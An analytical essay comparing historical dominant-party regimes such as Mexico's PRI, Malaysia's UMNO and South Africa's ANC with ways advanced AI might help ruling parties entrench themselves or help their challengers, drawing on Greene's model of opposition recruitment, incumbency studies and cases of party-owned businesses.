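# How AI could help ruling parties stay in power: a comparison with dominant-party regimes

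## What a dominant-party regime is, and how to compare it with AI

A dominant-party regime is a political system in which one party wins national elections for decades even though other parties can legally compete. The best-known example is Mexico, where the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its forerunners held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. Such parties kept holding elections but made it very hard for themselves to lose. They spent public money on their own campaigns, gave jobs to supporters, filled government offices with loyal people, and pressured newspapers, courts and election officials. This took a great deal of human labour. Advanced AI, meaning systems that can persuade, classify, predict and do skilled office work at least as well as trained staff, could take over part of it. Nobody knows yet whether that would keep a ruling party in office for longer or help its rivals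 just as much. But political scientists know a fair amount about how the older parties kept power and why they lost it, so the comparison can start from that record.

Greene (2007), in *Creating Competition*, calls a party dominant once it has led both the executive and the legislature for at least twenty years or four elections in a row. In a presidential system, the party must hold the presidency and more than half the seats in the legislature. In a parliamentary system, it must hold the premiership and at least as many seats as any rival, and no government can be formed without it. Voters must also choose the government in regular elections, every opposition group must be allowed to form a party and run, and the incumbent (the party or leader in control of the national government) must not repeatedly overturn results by fraud. Greene still considers these elections "substantially unfair",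 because the incumbent starts with far more money and makes life hard for anyone who joins a challenger.

Dominant-party regimes differ from one-party states such as China because they let other parties run in elections. Magaloni and Kricheli (2010) draw the same line in *Political Order and One-Party Rule*, although they use "one-party" for both. In their terms, single-party regimes forbid opposition parties to stand, while dominant-party regimes let them stand but usually do not let them take power. Both differ from a coup, in which a group, usually of soldiers, seizes the government by force. Magaloni and Kricheli cite research showing that dictatorships with a ruling party suffer fewer coups and last longer than other dictatorships.

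It is harder to tell a dominant party from a popular government that voters re-elect on merit. Greene's thresholds measure how long a party rules, not why, and his list includes Sweden's Social Democrats, who governed from 1936 to 1976 in a country with full civil liberties. Telling them apart requires a second term, entrenchment. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines it broadly, as political change becoming more difficult than it otherwise would, or should, be. The definition covers changes to formal rules, such as redrawn electoral districts, and ordinary laws with the same effect. In 2011, for example, Wisconsin's Republican legislature curbed the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which tend to support Democrats, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Levinson and Sachs end up doubting that the idea has clear limits,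 and on their definition it probably has none. For ruling parties, it is more useful to define entrenchment narrowly, as making removal from office harder by means other than winning over voters with policy and performance. By this definition, a government entrenches itself if it withholds pensions from villages that voted against it, but not if it campaigns by raising pensions before an election.

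Greene has some evidence that merit does not explain most of his cases. In 1994, 43% of the Mexican voters with the worst opinion of the PRI's economic record still planned to vote for the party. In Taiwan in 1996, 51% of those who thought worst of the ruling party's dealings with China planned to vote for it. These figures don't prove the point, since a voter can dislike a government's record and sincerely think the alternatives are worse. Greene answers that the incumbent's advantages helped make the alternatives worse, by leaving opposition parties to people with views far from the average voter's.

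He found sixteen dominant-party systems in all and sorted them by how they treated opponents. In the democratic ones, such as Japan, Italy, India and Israel, joining the opposition cost a politician career prospects and little else. In the authoritarian ones, such as Mexico, Malaysia, Taiwan and Senegal, it could also cost a job, a beating or a prison term, though the repression was occasional and aimed at particular people. Average civil-liberties scores from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries from 1 (most free) to 7, follow the same order: 2.0 for democracies where power changes hands, 2.5 for dominant-party democracies, 3.7 for authoritarian dominant-party regimes and 5.4 for one-party states. (Greene writes that eight of his cases are authoritarian but names seven, one of them, Botswana, with some hesitation. The other nine include South Africa's white-only electorate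 under apartheid.)

Twelve of the sixteen had ended by 2007. The other four were in Malaysia, Singapore, Botswana and Luxembourg, and only Singapore's People's Action Party has stayed in office without a break since.

### Mexico, Malaysia and South Africa

The PRI began in 1929 as a league of regional strongmen left over from the revolution of 1910–1917, whose heir it claimed to be, and took its final name in 1946. LASA Forum's *Revolution and Democratic Pluralism in Mexico* traces its hold on power to a huge system of patronage (jobs, benefits, contracts or favours in exchange for political support) that ran through unions, peasant leagues and professional associations, and to rules that let opposition parties register and compete without much chance of winning. The PRI administered those rules itself. According to Greene's book chapter, *The Puzzle of Single-Party Dominance* (2007), the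 party won every governorship until 1989 and kept its majority in Congress until 1997. Greene dates the end of its dominance to 1997, three years before it lost the presidency.

In Malaysia, the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO) led every government from independence in 1957 until 2018, for most of that time at the head of the Barisan Nasional coalition. It presented itself as the party that had won independence and that protected the Malay majority. John Funston, a specialist in Malay political parties, considers the racial riots of May 1969 the turning point, after which a British-style democracy gave way to a "semi-democracy" under Malay control. Greene dates dominant-party rule from 1974, once competitive elections had resumed. Freedom House's *Malaysia* attributes the coalition's long rule to manipulated electoral districts, appeals to ethnic nationalism, restrictive speech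 laws and political prosecutions of opposition leaders. Greene puts more weight on patronage funded by a large public sector. Bridget Welsh notes that the coalition's defeat in 2018 brought the first change of federal government in the country's history.

South Africa's African National Congress (ANC) led the struggle against apartheid and won the first election open to all adults, in 1994. Of the three parties, it had the strongest founding claim and the freest elections. That claim, broad welfare grants and the placing of party loyalists in state posts helped it keep its majority for thirty years. It lost the majority in 2024 and went into coalition. The ANC is not among Greene's sixteen. When he wrote, it had won three elections and governed for thirteen years, so he mentions South Africa only as having a "potentially dominant" party. His South African case is the National Party, the party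 of apartheid, which by his count ruled from 1953 to 1994.

| Country | Party | Period of dominance | Greene's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | PRI | 1929–1997 | Authoritarian |
| Malaysia | UMNO | 1974–2018 | Authoritarian |
| South Africa | ANC | 1994–2024 (majority) | Not listed: too recent |
| Japan | Liberal Democratic Party | 1955–1993 | Democratic |
| Taiwan | Kuomintang | 1987–2000 | Authoritarian |
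| Singapore | People's Action Party | 1981– | Authoritarian |
| Hungary | Fidesz | 2010–2026 | Not listed: later |

Greene's dates for the Kuomintang and the People's Action Party start long after each party began governing because he counts only the years in which opponents could really compete. Fidesz governed for sixteen years, until it lost power in April 2026, and qualifies because it won four elections in a row.

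### How long election winners usually last

These are exceptional parties, and it helps to know what normally happens after a party wins. Descamps, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Incumbency Advantage*, estimated this from 2,709 national elections held since 1945. Comparing all winners with all losers would mislead, because winners may simply be better liked. So they compared parties that barely won with parties that barely lost, using the equation

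Y = α + βT + γX + δTX + ε

Here Y is 1 if the party is in power at some later date and 0 if not, X is its margin of victory (negative for the runner-up), T is 1 for the winner and 0 for the runner-up, and ε is everything else. At a margin of zero, the terms containing X vanish, and β is the effect of winning itself.

On average, the difference is small and fades quickly. Six months after the winner's term should have ended, it is 10 percentage points more likely to hold power than the close runner-up, though this estimate is shaky (its p-value is 0.065, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). Three years after the scheduled end of the term, the winner has no detectable advantage. The difference also varies widely by region, with a gain of 42 points in Africa and 26 in Western Europe and North America, but a loss of 17 in Asia and Oceania.

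In established democracies, the advantage comes from doing better at the next fair election. But in autocracies, a narrow winner is 20 percentage points more likely to be in power after its term, even though, by the same method, it is 14 points less likely to win the next election. Descamps and colleagues attribute this gap to incumbents making the next election unfair, moving it, or never holding it. In the least democratic fifth of countries, the next election came late or not at all after 17% of elections, compared with 2% in the most democratic fifth.

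The figures for autocracies call for some caution because narrow winners there were already more likely to have been in power before the vote. This suggests that incumbents tip close results in their favor, so part of the 20 points may reflect an advantage the party already had. The method also depends on close races, which a party like the PRI did not have in its strongest decades. The study still gives a baseline, which is that holding office does not by itself keep a party in power for long, and that where elections are weak, the advantage comes mostly from tampering with them. Descamps and colleagues also find that the advantage has generally shrunk in recent decades, although it has grown in autocracies since 1990. Their data stop in 2023, before AI could do much of a party's work.

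### What AI can do, and four questions about it

By late 2026 AI can do a great deal of that work, though unevenly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time a human needs for software tasks that the AI completes with 50% probability. Early in the year the longest horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By November it was about a working week and doubling about every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). METR researchers add that the capabilities are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Most of a party machine's work isn't software,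 so a test called GDPval may be more relevant. According to Epoch AI, a research group, it uses 1,320 pieces of real work from 44 occupations, such as documents and spreadsheets. Experts compare the AI's version with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The best models now match or beat the professional in most comparisons. They do worse where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new tests, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). This probably means AI can already sort voter lists, draft letters and process applications for a ruling party, but is less reliable at deciding which governor to trust.

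Ability alone does not tell us whether a party would become harder to remove. For each mechanism that kept older parties in power, there are four things to ask:

1. What limited it historically?
2. Does AI remove that limit?
3. Do challengers gain as much from AI as the incumbent does?
4. What has anyone observed so far?

Magaloni and Kricheli describe regimes that give benefits to loyal citizens and withdraw them from voters who defect. They point out that this requires an organisation able to find out who is loyal. Communist parties did this by placing members in workplaces, schools and sometimes families, so their monitoring was limited by the number of members they had in those places. AI can read and classify records far more cheaply than party members can, but this helps only where records exist and reveal something about loyalty. A challenger can buy the same software but not the government's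 tax and benefit files. Test results showing that an AI system could identify disloyal voters are also weaker evidence than the record of a party that has done so.

### Where the comparison could mislead

Extrapolating from these sixteen cases would be risky even without a new technology. Greene writes that there are too few countries for a meaningful statistical comparison between them, and he tests his theory mainly on surveys of Mexican party members. In 2007 he expected privatisation to send most dominant-party systems "the way of the dinosaurs", but Fidesz began its run in power three years later. In Mexico, according to LASA Forum, the governing party Morena has since revived several of the PRI's methods, including its use of state resources.

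A twenty-year threshold also creates a selection problem, because it excludes parties that used the same methods but lost power after, say, twelve years. Greene has a decent reason for the threshold. Without one, he would have to identify dominant parties by the mechanisms that are supposed to explain their dominance. But leaving out the parties that failed makes those mechanisms look stronger than they are. Magaloni and Kricheli raise a related doubt about dictatorships, where the conditions that lead a ruler to build a party might have kept him in power even without one.

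An AI workforce could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The older parties relied on people who wanted pay, promotion or a share of the spoils in return. Those who did not get it could leak documents, stay at home on election day or join a rival. This dependence constrained the parties, even where nobody had designed it to. If AI agents did most of the work, much of that constraint might disappear, and none of the sixteen systems includes a party that could do without those people.

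## How public money keeps challengers weak

Challengers also depend on people, but few people in a dominant-party regime have a practical reason to work for them. An ambitious politician does better in the ruling party, and a businessman who gives money to its opponents may lose his next contract. Yet opposition parties existed in all sixteen systems Greene identified, and some of them ran and lost for half a century. He tries to explain why anyone joined them and why they stayed so small.

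### The puzzle

Challengers in dominant-party regimes survived but kept losing, with policies to one side of what most voters wanted. In Mexico, the National Action Party (PAN) stood to the right of the ruling PRI on the economy and the Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD) stood to its left, while most voters were somewhere in the middle. Standard theories of party competition can explain why challengers lose or why they survive, but not both. If no party has a special advantage, a challenger should adopt policies close to what the average voter wants and start winning fairly soon. If the ruling party has a large advantage, nobody who wants a political career should run for another party, and the challengers should disappear.

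Social divisions and electoral rules don't explain this either. Greene compared dominant-party systems with democracies in which power changes hands. The two groups had similar levels of ethnic and linguistic division. They also elected similar numbers of legislators per district, which normally affects how many parties can compete. But the dominant-party systems had about 1.3 fewer parties, on a count that gives large parties more weight. Only three of the twelve dominant parties that had lost power did so after a change in the size of electoral districts.

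Greene argues that challenger parties are left to people whose views most voters don't share, because of the ruling party's money and the personal sacrifices that opposing it requires.

### Five illicit resources

Incumbents have some advantages everywhere, such as easier fundraising and a publicly paid staff. Greene uses the term "hyper-incumbency advantages" for something much larger, which belongs to the whole party rather than to individual politicians. The party turns the state's own resources to partisan use, and he lists five ways of doing it:

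- It diverts money from state-owned companies. Political appointees run these companies, their accounts are hard to follow, and they exchange so many payments with the treasury that a diversion is easy to hide.
- It takes money straight from the public budget, through secret items that the executive controls or funds set aside for the party's own legislators.
- It gives public jobs to supporters and withholds them from opponents.
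- It collects kickbacks and illegal donations from private firms that need contracts or protection from competition.
- It campaigns with government phones, postage, vehicles and offices, and with public employees.

In Taiwan, Malaysia and Israel the ruling parties were also allowed to own businesses, usually in industries that the state sheltered from competition.

The public resources involved could be very large. In Italy, the public bureaucracy grew from 7.8% of the workforce before the Second World War to 22.3% in 1981, and only members of the ruling Christian Democrats could get jobs in it. In Malaysia, a programme that began in the 1970s to move wealth from the Chinese minority to Malays raised public development spending to nearly 15% of national income and increased public employment by half. Local government offices there regularly worked on the election campaigns of the ruling party,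 UMNO.

Greene points out that many countries with large public sectors have no dominant party. To stay in power with public money, a ruling party must also control the careers of officials, so that they don't block the diversion of funds. And campaign-finance law must be missing, or enforced by an authority that the party controls. Under these conditions, private money does little to correct the imbalance. Large donors in the United States often give something to the party they like less, in case it wins. In a dominant-party regime, donors expect the opposition to lose and fear retaliation if they help it.

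### Who joins a party that will probably lose

Greene turns this into a model of one decision. A citizen who wants to be active in politics chooses between the dominant party and a challenger. Policy views lie on a line from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and citizens are spread evenly along it. Some citizens are office-seekers, who mainly want to win elections. For them, the payoff from joining party k is

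pₖ[sₖu(o) + u(eₖ)] − cₖ

Here pₖ is the party's chance of winning, sₖ is the citizen's chance of getting its nomination, u(o) is the value of holding office, and cₖ is the personal cost of joining. The remaining term, u(eₖ), is the value of speaking up for the party's policies, which depends on how far the party's position xₖ is from the citizen's own position xᵢ:

u(eₖ) = q − (xₖ − xᵢ)²

The constant q only keeps this value from going below zero. Because the distance is squared, large disagreements matter disproportionately more than small ones.

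Other citizens are message-seekers, who care more about spreading a cause than about holding office. Their payoff is

u(eₖ)[pₖ + a constant] − cₖ

The added constant represents the benefit that people who join a challenger party get from arguing for their views, even if the party is certain to lose. Without such people, Greene's challengers would struggle to exist.

In the model, whatever a party's policies, its chance of winning (p) is lower if its rival can outspend it on advertising, canvassing and patronage. The term c includes repression, as well as the salary and connections that a person gives up by not joining the ruling party.

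Suppose, using invented numbers, that the incumbent is at 0 and the challenger is at −0.5. Let q be 2.25, let s, u(o) and the message-seeker's constant each be 1, and let the two parties' chances of winning add up to 1. A citizen at −1, the far left, is 1 away from the incumbent, so speaking for it is worth 2.25 − 1 = 1.25 to her. She is 0.5 away from the challenger, so speaking for it is worth 2.25 − 0.25 = 2.

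Suppose a person on the far left is an office-seeker and the challenger's chance of winning is p. Joining the challenger gives her an expected payoff of p(1 + 2) = 3p, and joining the incumbent gives her (1 − p)(1 + 1.25) = 2.25(1 − p). These are equal when p is about 0.43, so even someone with her views will join the incumbent unless the challenger has at least a 43% chance. If joining the challenger also lowers her payoff by 0.2 relative to joining the incumbent, the threshold rises to 47%. A message-seeker with the same views compares 2(p + 1) with 1.25(2 − p), and joins the challenger at 15%, or at 22% with the same 0.2 reduction.

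The same sums for a more moderate citizen, who agrees exactly with the challenger, give higher figures:

| Lowest chance of winning at which the citizen joins the challenger | Far left (−1) | Moderate left (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Office-seeker | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Office-seeker, extra cost of 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Message-seeker | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Message-seeker, extra cost of 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

A challenger with a 30% chance would therefore attract only far-left message-seekers. Greene assumes that a challenger's policy is the average of its members' views, so a party with members like these would move away from the voters it needs. This probably lowers its chance of winning further, although the model doesn't prove it. Greene sets p by hand here because deriving it from the parties' positions would make the equations circular. (He says that his book has a version that does derive it from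 voters' choices.)

High personal costs of joining a challenger help the incumbent only up to a point. In Greene's simulations, once these costs reach a certain level, no office-seeker joins until the challenger's chance of winning is about 12%, and at a still higher level that chance has to be 48%. Opponents may then give up on elections and turn to protest or revolution. Something like this happened in Mexico in 1976, when neither the left nor the right took part in the election and the PRI's victory lost much of its value. The party eased repression and changed the electoral rules the next year to bring its opponents back.

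### The test in Mexico

To test the model, Greene needed to know what kind of people had joined the opposition under different conditions. Between March and November 1999, he and a team of interviewers collected 1,470 survey responses from leaders and activists of the PRI, the PAN and the PRD. They asked each person for their views on the economy and democracy, and which post they would most like to have. Greene classified those who wanted to run for office as office-seekers and those who preferred party work as message-seekers.

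The PRI's finances were secret, and no figures for campaign spending exist from before 1994. Greene therefore used state-owned enterprises' share of GDP as a rough measure of the money available to the party. That share was about 17% in the 1970s, rose to 22.3% in 1983 and fell to 5.5% by 2000, as the PRI's own governments sold the enterprises off. He assigned each respondent the share from the year that person joined the opposition. To measure the personal risks of joining, he used Freedom House's civil-liberties scores, which he raised by 10% for 1972–1976 because the extent of torture and disappearances in that period became known only later.

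The results mostly fit the model. Office-seekers who joined when the state sector was large held more extreme economic views, further left in the PRD and further right in the PAN. Greene estimates that a fall in the state sector the size of the 1983–2000 decline would move new office-seekers towards the centre by about 0.34 points in the PAN and 0.22 in the PRD, on a scale where one point is roughly a standard deviation. These shifts are moderate. Greene calls the overall effect large, but he includes the effect of declining repression in it. Message-seekers changed less, as he had predicted. Office-seekers also became more common, rising from about half of those who joined the PAN in the 1970s to nearly 60% in the 1990s, and from about 55% to nearly 70% on the left.

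The regressions explain only 10–12% of the variation in people's views, so the PRI's money and repression, at least as Greene measures them, don't account for most of what makes one activist more radical than another. The theory can still hold, because it is about who joins on average. The sample is also smaller than it sounds, with about 250 people from the PRD and 520 from the PAN in the regressions.

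A bigger problem is that Greene measured conditions at earlier dates but views only in 1999, a design he himself calls "faux longitudinal." People who had left politics before 1999 are missing, and those who stayed had years to change their minds. He argues that if everyone had learned from events in the same way, the differences between older and newer members would have shrunk, so the differences he still finds are probably real. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out other changes between one generation of recruits and the next. For example, a Mexican socialist who joined in 1995, unlike one who joined in 1975, had already seen the Soviet Union collapse.

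The state sector grew before it shrank, which should help separate its effect from that of a steady change in ideas. Greene plots the views his regression predicts for each year's recruits, and these become more moderate at about the right times. Because the plot doesn't show the recruits' actual answers, it cannot settle which of the two explains the change.

The PRI's share of campaign spending also fell, as he expected, from 72% in 1994 to 38% in 2000. Privatisation can't explain the whole fall, though, because the party had meanwhile agreed to public funding for its rivals. The evidence from outside Mexico is stronger. Greene (2010) compares election results across countries and over time in *The Political Economy of Authoritarian Single-Party Dominance*, and finds that dominant parties keep winning despite poor economic performance as long as they can use public resources, and lose when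 privatisation takes those resources away. Italy fits this pattern. In the 1980s and early 1990s, investment in its fund for developing the south fell by more than 80% and over 150,000 public jobs disappeared, and the Christian Democrats collapsed in 1992. Prosecutors had by then exposed the party's illegal funding, but Greene argues that they could do so only because its vote had fallen far enough for parliament to lift politicians' immunity.

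### Money or economic crisis?

Other researchers of the PRI give more weight to voters and the economy. In *Voting for Autocracy*, Magaloni (2006) agrees with Greene that fraud does not explain the party's long rule. Before 1982, the PRI won most elections by huge margins with little need for fraud, and the opposition ran no candidate in most rural districts. Magaloni argues that these margins helped the party by showing its ambitious politicians that leaving was hopeless.

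To explain why voters went along with this, *Tragic Brilliance* (Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast, 2003) models the PRI's threat to punish places that elected the opposition. According to a Hoover Institution article that makes the same argument, local governments got about 80% of their money from higher levels of government, which the PRI controlled. A town that voted for the opposition could lose that money and would not change the national government by itself. So a majority of towns could prefer the opposition while each of them kept voting for the PRI. In this theory, public money influences voters instead of potential candidates, so even a moderate, well-run challenger would lose if voters were afraid to be the first to support it.

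The opposition's gains came suddenly, which fits Magaloni's account better than Greene's. The opposition won about 8% of single-member congressional districts in 1994 and nearly 50% in 1997. By then the state sector had been shrinking for more than a decade, and Greene's model has no mechanism that would turn a gradual decline into such a jump. The Hoover article describes a tipping point. Once some places had voted for the opposition, voters elsewhere expected more to follow, and punishment became less of a threat. The peso crisis of 1994 and the recession after it led most of the remaining places to switch.

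*Mexico Since 1980* dates the start of the PRI's troubles earlier, to the government's seizure of the banks in September 1982. Owners of small and medium-sized businesses began to defect to the PAN, and the austerity that followed reduced the PRI's support among unionised workers. Greene accepts that the debt crisis of 1982 turned many voters against the party. But the state sector was still at its largest, and the business owners who joined the PAN favoured free markets much more than the average voter did. The PRI kept its majority in Congress for another fifteen years after the 1982 crisis, but for less than three after the crisis of 1994.

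Both crises hurt voters badly, but the PRI survived the first, when it was rich, and lost its majority soon after the second, when it was poorer and its rivals were more moderate. Two cases can't prove much, but the most plausible reading is that losing public money made the PRI beatable and the second crisis determined when it lost. Magaloni's account allows for this, because the voters in *Judging Economic Performance in Hard Times*, a chapter of her book, respond to patronage, performance, ideology and fear of violence.

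Evidence from other countries is mixed. Reuter and Gandhi (2010), in *Economic Performance and Elite Defection from Hegemonic Parties*, studied 227 elections between 1946 and 2004. They found that politicians were more likely to desert a ruling party when incomes were falling, and that these desertions made the party more likely to lose power. This suggests that a poor economy can harm a dominant party even without privatisation. They acknowledge that earlier research on Mexico and Taiwan found no link between economic crisis and desertion.

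An early lead is another, simpler explanation for long rule. *Who's Dominant?* (2010) uses a looser definition than Greene's and counts more than 40 dominant-party systems between 1950 and 2006. It finds that most of the long-lived parties had either founded the competitive system or won its first elections. The median party with such a start lasted about twice as long as others. Part of the apparent effect of public money may therefore be an early lead that wore off slowly. But these parties varied enormously in how long they lasted, and access to public money could be one reason.

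### What AI gives a challenger

Historically, the size of the state and the independence of its officials limited how much public money a party could use. AI doesn't remove these limits directly, although income from AI might one day replace the money that parties like the PRI lost. AI can already change how much a party gets for its money, and challengers may well gain more from this than the incumbent.

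In Greene's account, a poor challenger falls behind in advertising, canvassing staff and patronage. Until the 1990s, the parties that opposed the PRI had only a handful of paid staff and could barely afford to run their offices, and their candidates largely paid for their own campaigns. A party in that position could now use AI to draft leaflets, translate them into minority languages, search the government's budget for waste, answer voters' questions and prepare briefings for candidates in every district. The incumbent can use the same tools, but its ministries already employ many people who can do this work, so the extra help adds less. AI should therefore raise the challenger's chance of winning, p in Greene's model, though nobody has measured by how much in a dominant-party regime.

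AI may also make challengers less extreme. In the model, a challenger drifts from the centre because the committed activists it depends on shape its policies. If software does more of the research and writing, a moderate leader can run a campaign without first recruiting thousands of people who detest the government. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections*, suggest that parties could also use AI-driven tools such as Pol.is to collect voters' opinions on a large scale and adjust their platforms to match. They are surprised that so few parties do this. Under Greene's theory, when challengers to dominant parties don't, it may be partly because their activists joined to change the country and don't want to move towards the average voter, however well they know what that voter thinks.

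Even with excellent AI, challengers can't offer patronage such as government jobs or repairs to a town's water supply. If Magaloni is right that voters supported the PRI because they feared losing public funds, better campaigning would have helped its opponents less than Greene's model implies. But it might still have helped voters see that other towns were ready to switch.

Challengers have used AI and other digital tools in elections, with mixed results. Former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison before Pakistan's February 2024 election. His party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), wrote speeches from notes he passed to his lawyers and played them in an AI copy of his voice, first at an online rally and later to claim victory. The party had lost the right to use its election symbol, so its candidates ran as independents. They won more seats than any party, but their rivals formed the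 government. AI clearly helped Khan keep campaigning from prison, but it is harder to say whether it won many votes, because he was already very popular.

In Venezuela in July 2024, opposition volunteers collected printed tally sheets from more than 80% of the country's voting machines, and the opposition published scans of them online. The sheets showed its candidate, Edmundo González, with about two-thirds of the vote. The election authority declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner anyway, and González went into exile. The effort relied mainly on thousands of witnesses at polling stations, along with phones, scanners and a database, rather than on AI. AI would make it faster to read and compare such sheets, but people would still have to collect them in person. In Hungary in 2026, the incumbent party, Fidesz, campaigned with AI and lost, so a challenger can win even when the incumbent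 uses the technology.

There is more systematic evidence from the United States on an earlier technology, online fundraising. *Do Incumbents Still Enjoy a Financial Advantage?* (Myers, Silfa and colleagues, 2025) studies more than 86,000 federal and state elections and, like Descamps and colleagues, compares narrow winners with narrow losers. Up to 2010, a narrow win raised a party's share of campaign donations for that seat at the next election by about 23 percentage points. Since then the effect has shrunk by roughly 25–50%, though the estimate for statewide offices such as governor is imprecise.

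Individual donors account for the whole decline. In races for Congress, incumbents' advantage among these donors fell from about 14 points to 3. It fell most among small donors, and Myers and colleagues suggest that convenient donation websites and stronger party loyalty may be part of the reason. But corporate political action committees, which give money on behalf of businesses, increased their preference for incumbents in Congress from about 49 points to 65.

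The pattern is relevant even though American incumbents don't control the state as the PRI did, and the data end in 2022, before campaigns could have made much use of today's AI. Cheap technology may help challengers raise money from citizens who already agree with them, while firms that want something from the government continue to give money to incumbents. These firms would matter more in a dominant-party regime, where far more firms depend on the government.

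### When the gain disappears

The challenger's advantage depends on access to AI about as good as the incumbent's. Sanders and Schneier expected the Republicans, who held the presidency, to use AI much more than the Democrats in the 2026 American midterm elections. The White House was already using executive orders and government purchasing to influence the values built into AI models, and technology companies were trying to stay on good terms with it. The Democrats were mostly reacting. Sanders and Schneier argued that if AI improves campaigning even somewhat, this gap in use could give one party a systematic advantage. They had not measured such an effect, and they thought the gap came from political choices that could change.

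A ruling party with more power over business could go further by pressing AI companies to refuse opposition customers, or by making their licences depend on doing so. Challengers could respond by running downloadable models on their own computers. That would probably be enough for leaflets and translation, where a slightly weaker model does nearly as well, but it would help less when both sides are using AI to outplan each other.

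Personal costs can cancel the gain even when access is equal. In the example above, suppose that AI raises the challenger's chance of winning from 40% to 50%. Moderate office-seekers, who join at 48%, would now join, and the party would start to look like one that could govern. But if the government raises the personal cost of joining by 0.2, for instance by using AI to identify who joins, these moderates need 51% and stay away. Far-left office-seekers still join, since they need only 47%. The challenger would then have better tools and a better chance of winning than before, but would still be too extreme for most voters.

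AI can reduce the number of people who have to take such risks. After the vote in Venezuela, a group of journalists used AI-generated presenters to read their reports so that no reporter's face appeared on screen. A party can protect some of its writers and researchers in a similar way. It can't hide its candidates, because their names are on the ballot, and an authoritarian government could still cut off their water and electricity.

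## AI companies and AI revenue as a source of partisan funds

Candidates also need money, and several ruling parties had a source that no challenger could copy. They owned companies, or had friends hold companies for them, and the governments they ran gave those companies contracts or kept competitors out. AI might revive this if a government gained enough power over a handful of AI firms to make them useful to the party in office, or if taxes on AI one day paid for so much of the state that the government depended less on its citizens.

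### Companies that belonged to the party

Taiwan's Kuomintang probably built the largest of these business empires. Abegaz (2011), in *Political Parties in Business*, traces it to property the Nationalist government seized after Japanese colonial rule ended and to assets the party brought from mainland China in the late 1940s. The government then gave party firms public contracts without competition and overpaid them from the state budget. Around 1990 these firms produced about 6% of national output. Abegaz thinks the party wanted its own companies, in addition to state-owned ones, partly because it feared that large private firms would become independent centres of power. The profits paid for welfare for war veterans and for getting voters to the polls.

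UMNO's ownership was harder to see. Gomez and Jomo (1997), in *Malaysia's Political Economy*, describe how the party relied on trusted businessmen to hold shares for it. One of them, Halim Saad, controlled a private company with a large stake in the engineering firm UEM. As The Edge's *What do the others own?* recounts, UEM received the contracts for Malaysia's North–South Expressway and for a second road link to Singapore. Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad defended the expressway award partly by saying that UMNO had to pay for its new headquarters. By 2016, according to Newswav's *Explain the disappearance of RM100 bil in UMNO assets, says ex-UMNO official*, Gomez was warning that state-owned firms had taken over many of the party's old companies, which put them under the executive. (The 1MDB scandal, which came to light in those years, involved a state fund and not a party company.)

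The best-documented case is South African, because an American regulator obtained the emails. In a complaint against the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, the SEC (2015) alleged the following steps:

1. In 2005 Hitachi set up a South African subsidiary and sold 25% of it to Chancellor House, an investment company that the ANC had created to raise funds. Chancellor paid about $190,000. It had no engineering ability, but it had good connections at Eskom, the state electricity company.
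2. Hitachi promised Chancellor a "success fee" for any contract won substantially through its efforts. It put the promise in a separate, unsigned document because customers might see the shareholders' agreement.
3. In August 2007 Eskom chose a French-led group to build the first of two power stations. When those talks ran into difficulty, Hitachi's European subsidiary told Chancellor to help reopen the decision on the boilers. Eskom's chairman sat on the ANC's national executive, and an internal Hitachi memo described the balance of power on his board as ANC-driven and in Hitachi's favour.
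4. By the end of the year Hitachi had boiler contracts for both stations, worth about $5.6 billion.
5. Chancellor received about $1.1 million in success fees in 2008, $5 million in dividends and interest in 2012, and $4.4 million in 2014, when Hitachi bought back its shares.

The total was about $10.5 million, more than fifty times what Chancellor had paid but only about 0.2% of the contracts' value. A ruling party can therefore raise a useful sum from a tiny share of state spending.

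Hitachi paid a $19 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations, and the ANC denied wrongdoing. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Hitachi fine won’t lighten the darkness* (2015), South Africa's Public Protector, an official watchdog, found that Eskom's chairman had a conflict of interest but that it had not influenced the award. The complaint also does not trace money from Chancellor to an election campaign. The ANC's secretary general had admitted that Chancellor existed to fund the party, but in 2012 Chancellor promised not to pass Hitachi's dividends on to any party.

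The emails and interviews also help explain why private donors avoided challengers. Newspapers exposed the link between Chancellor and the ANC before Eskom awarded Hitachi either contract, yet Hitachi kept Chancellor as a partner and paid it the success fees in 2008. A Hitachi executive later explained the problem of having a governing party as a shareholder: "If we treat them really badly, who knows what can happen?" A manager who fears the governing party's reaction is unlikely to donate to the opposition.

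Party companies did not guarantee victory. The Kuomintang lost the presidency in 2000 while it still had stakes in more than 150 firms. Its opponents found recovering the money much harder than voting the party out. In 2016 a government committee declared that the party had obtained two of its biggest companies illegally, but the courts did not reject its appeal against their nationalisation until eight years later (Taipei Times, 2024). In July 2026 the party won a separate case over land worth NT$3.2 billion (about US$99 million), according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT wins legal battle over NT$3.2 billion party asset penalty* (2026).

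### Leverage over a few AI firms

A ruling party today could profit from AI companies without owning one, because they depend on government decisions. AI developers want government contracts and need permits for data centres and electricity, while chip makers need export licences. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for such licences. The money was meant for the Treasury, not a party, but the deal shows that a government can charge companies for such decisions. Because only a few companies make the most advanced models, a party would also have fewer owners to win over than the PRI or UMNO did.

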